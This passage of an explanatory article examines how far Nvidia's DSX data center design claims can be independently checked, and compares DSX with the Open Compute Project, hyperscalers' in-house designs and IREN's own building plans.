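Most of the numbers for DSX come from Nvidia or companies that work with it. Phaidra, for example, says the software it sells and DSX Max-Q together deliver about 10% more computing by reducing sudden rises in cooling demand, according to GamesBeat. Emerald AI's trials had outside partners, but Nvidia and National Grid have both invested in Emerald AI.

Nvidia can fairly answer that new hardware reaches its own laboratories first and that it has published a test other operators can run. Outside work supports parts of its case. Researchers with no product to sell have found that moderate power caps reduce GPUs' speed by a smaller percentage than their power use, and SemiAnalysis's model of 800 VDC partly supports Nvidia's efficiency claim. These results make Nvidia's claims plausible, but they can't confirm how much a whole site gains.

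Independent tests of the computers are more advanced than those of DSX. SemiAnalysis's public InferenceMAX benchmark compares Nvidia and AMD systems, including how many tokens they produce per megawatt. A similar test of DSX would need two comparable halls, one with DSX and one without, running the same mix of jobs for a year. It would measure electricity at the grid connection to include cooling and conversion losses. IREN could provide some of this evidence by publishing rack counts, output and meter readings from a hall before and after it installs MaxLPS.

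### Open Compute and the big companies' own designs

The main jointly developed alternative to DSX is the Open Compute Project (OCP), which Facebook, now Meta, started in 2011 by publishing its designs for servers and a data center in Oregon. Members contribute specifications for racks, power equipment and cooling, and other companies can build products from them. Nvidia's competitors can therefore help shape OCP's standards, while Nvidia alone would control DSX.

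Nvidia also contributed much of the mechanical design of its GB200 NVL72 rack to the Open Compute Project (OCP) in 2024, including the trays and details of the liquid cooling, but the chips remained proprietary. DSX also relies on open technology from elsewhere, such as Kubernetes, the MQTT messaging standard and the OpenUSD file format. A competitor can read and adapt most of the DSX OS code, but Nvidia decides what goes into the official version.

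High-voltage direct current shows how the two approaches can overlap. Microsoft, Meta and Google have worked through OCP on a separate power rack, called Mount Diablo, that supplies direct current at plus and minus 400 volts. A device connected across the positive and negative lines receives 800 volts, as in Nvidia's system. But the wiring, grounding and connectors can differ, so equipment for one system won't necessarily work with the other. An owner who wants the option of using either system could ask suppliers for converters that support both.

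The largest cloud companies also design their own buildings and chips.

| Company | Own AI chips | Example of its own design |
|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Project Deschutes, a coolant distribution unit it has shared through OCP |
| Microsoft | Maia | Fairwater, a two-story AI data center with short cables between racks |
| Meta | MTIA | Catalina, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell rack that follows OCP's rack standard |
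| Amazon | Trainium | A heat exchanger that adds liquid cooling to air-cooled halls |

Large cloud companies build so much that they can spread the cost of engineering over many sites and change a design to suit their own software. Their designs also show that Nvidia's chips work well outside DSX buildings. These companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data center products in its latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), and install many of them in halls they designed themselves.

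Nvidia's other data center customers, including AI clouds such as IREN, accounted for $47.5 billion in sales. Their share of Nvidia's data center sales rose from about 31% to 44% in a year. Few of them can afford a design team like Google's, so Nvidia has a good reason to supply a building plan along with the chips. Supplying the plan also makes Nvidia less dependent on customers that are developing competing chips.

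IREN is somewhere between these groups. It has its own Horizon design and a team that has built it once, but it hasn't yet built most of its planned capacity. It could keep its own building design, use DSX software where it raises output, and choose OCP parts where several manufacturers make them. Wider aisles and spare pipe connections at Sweetwater would add some cost now but make it easier to install another company's racks when the first customer's contract ends.
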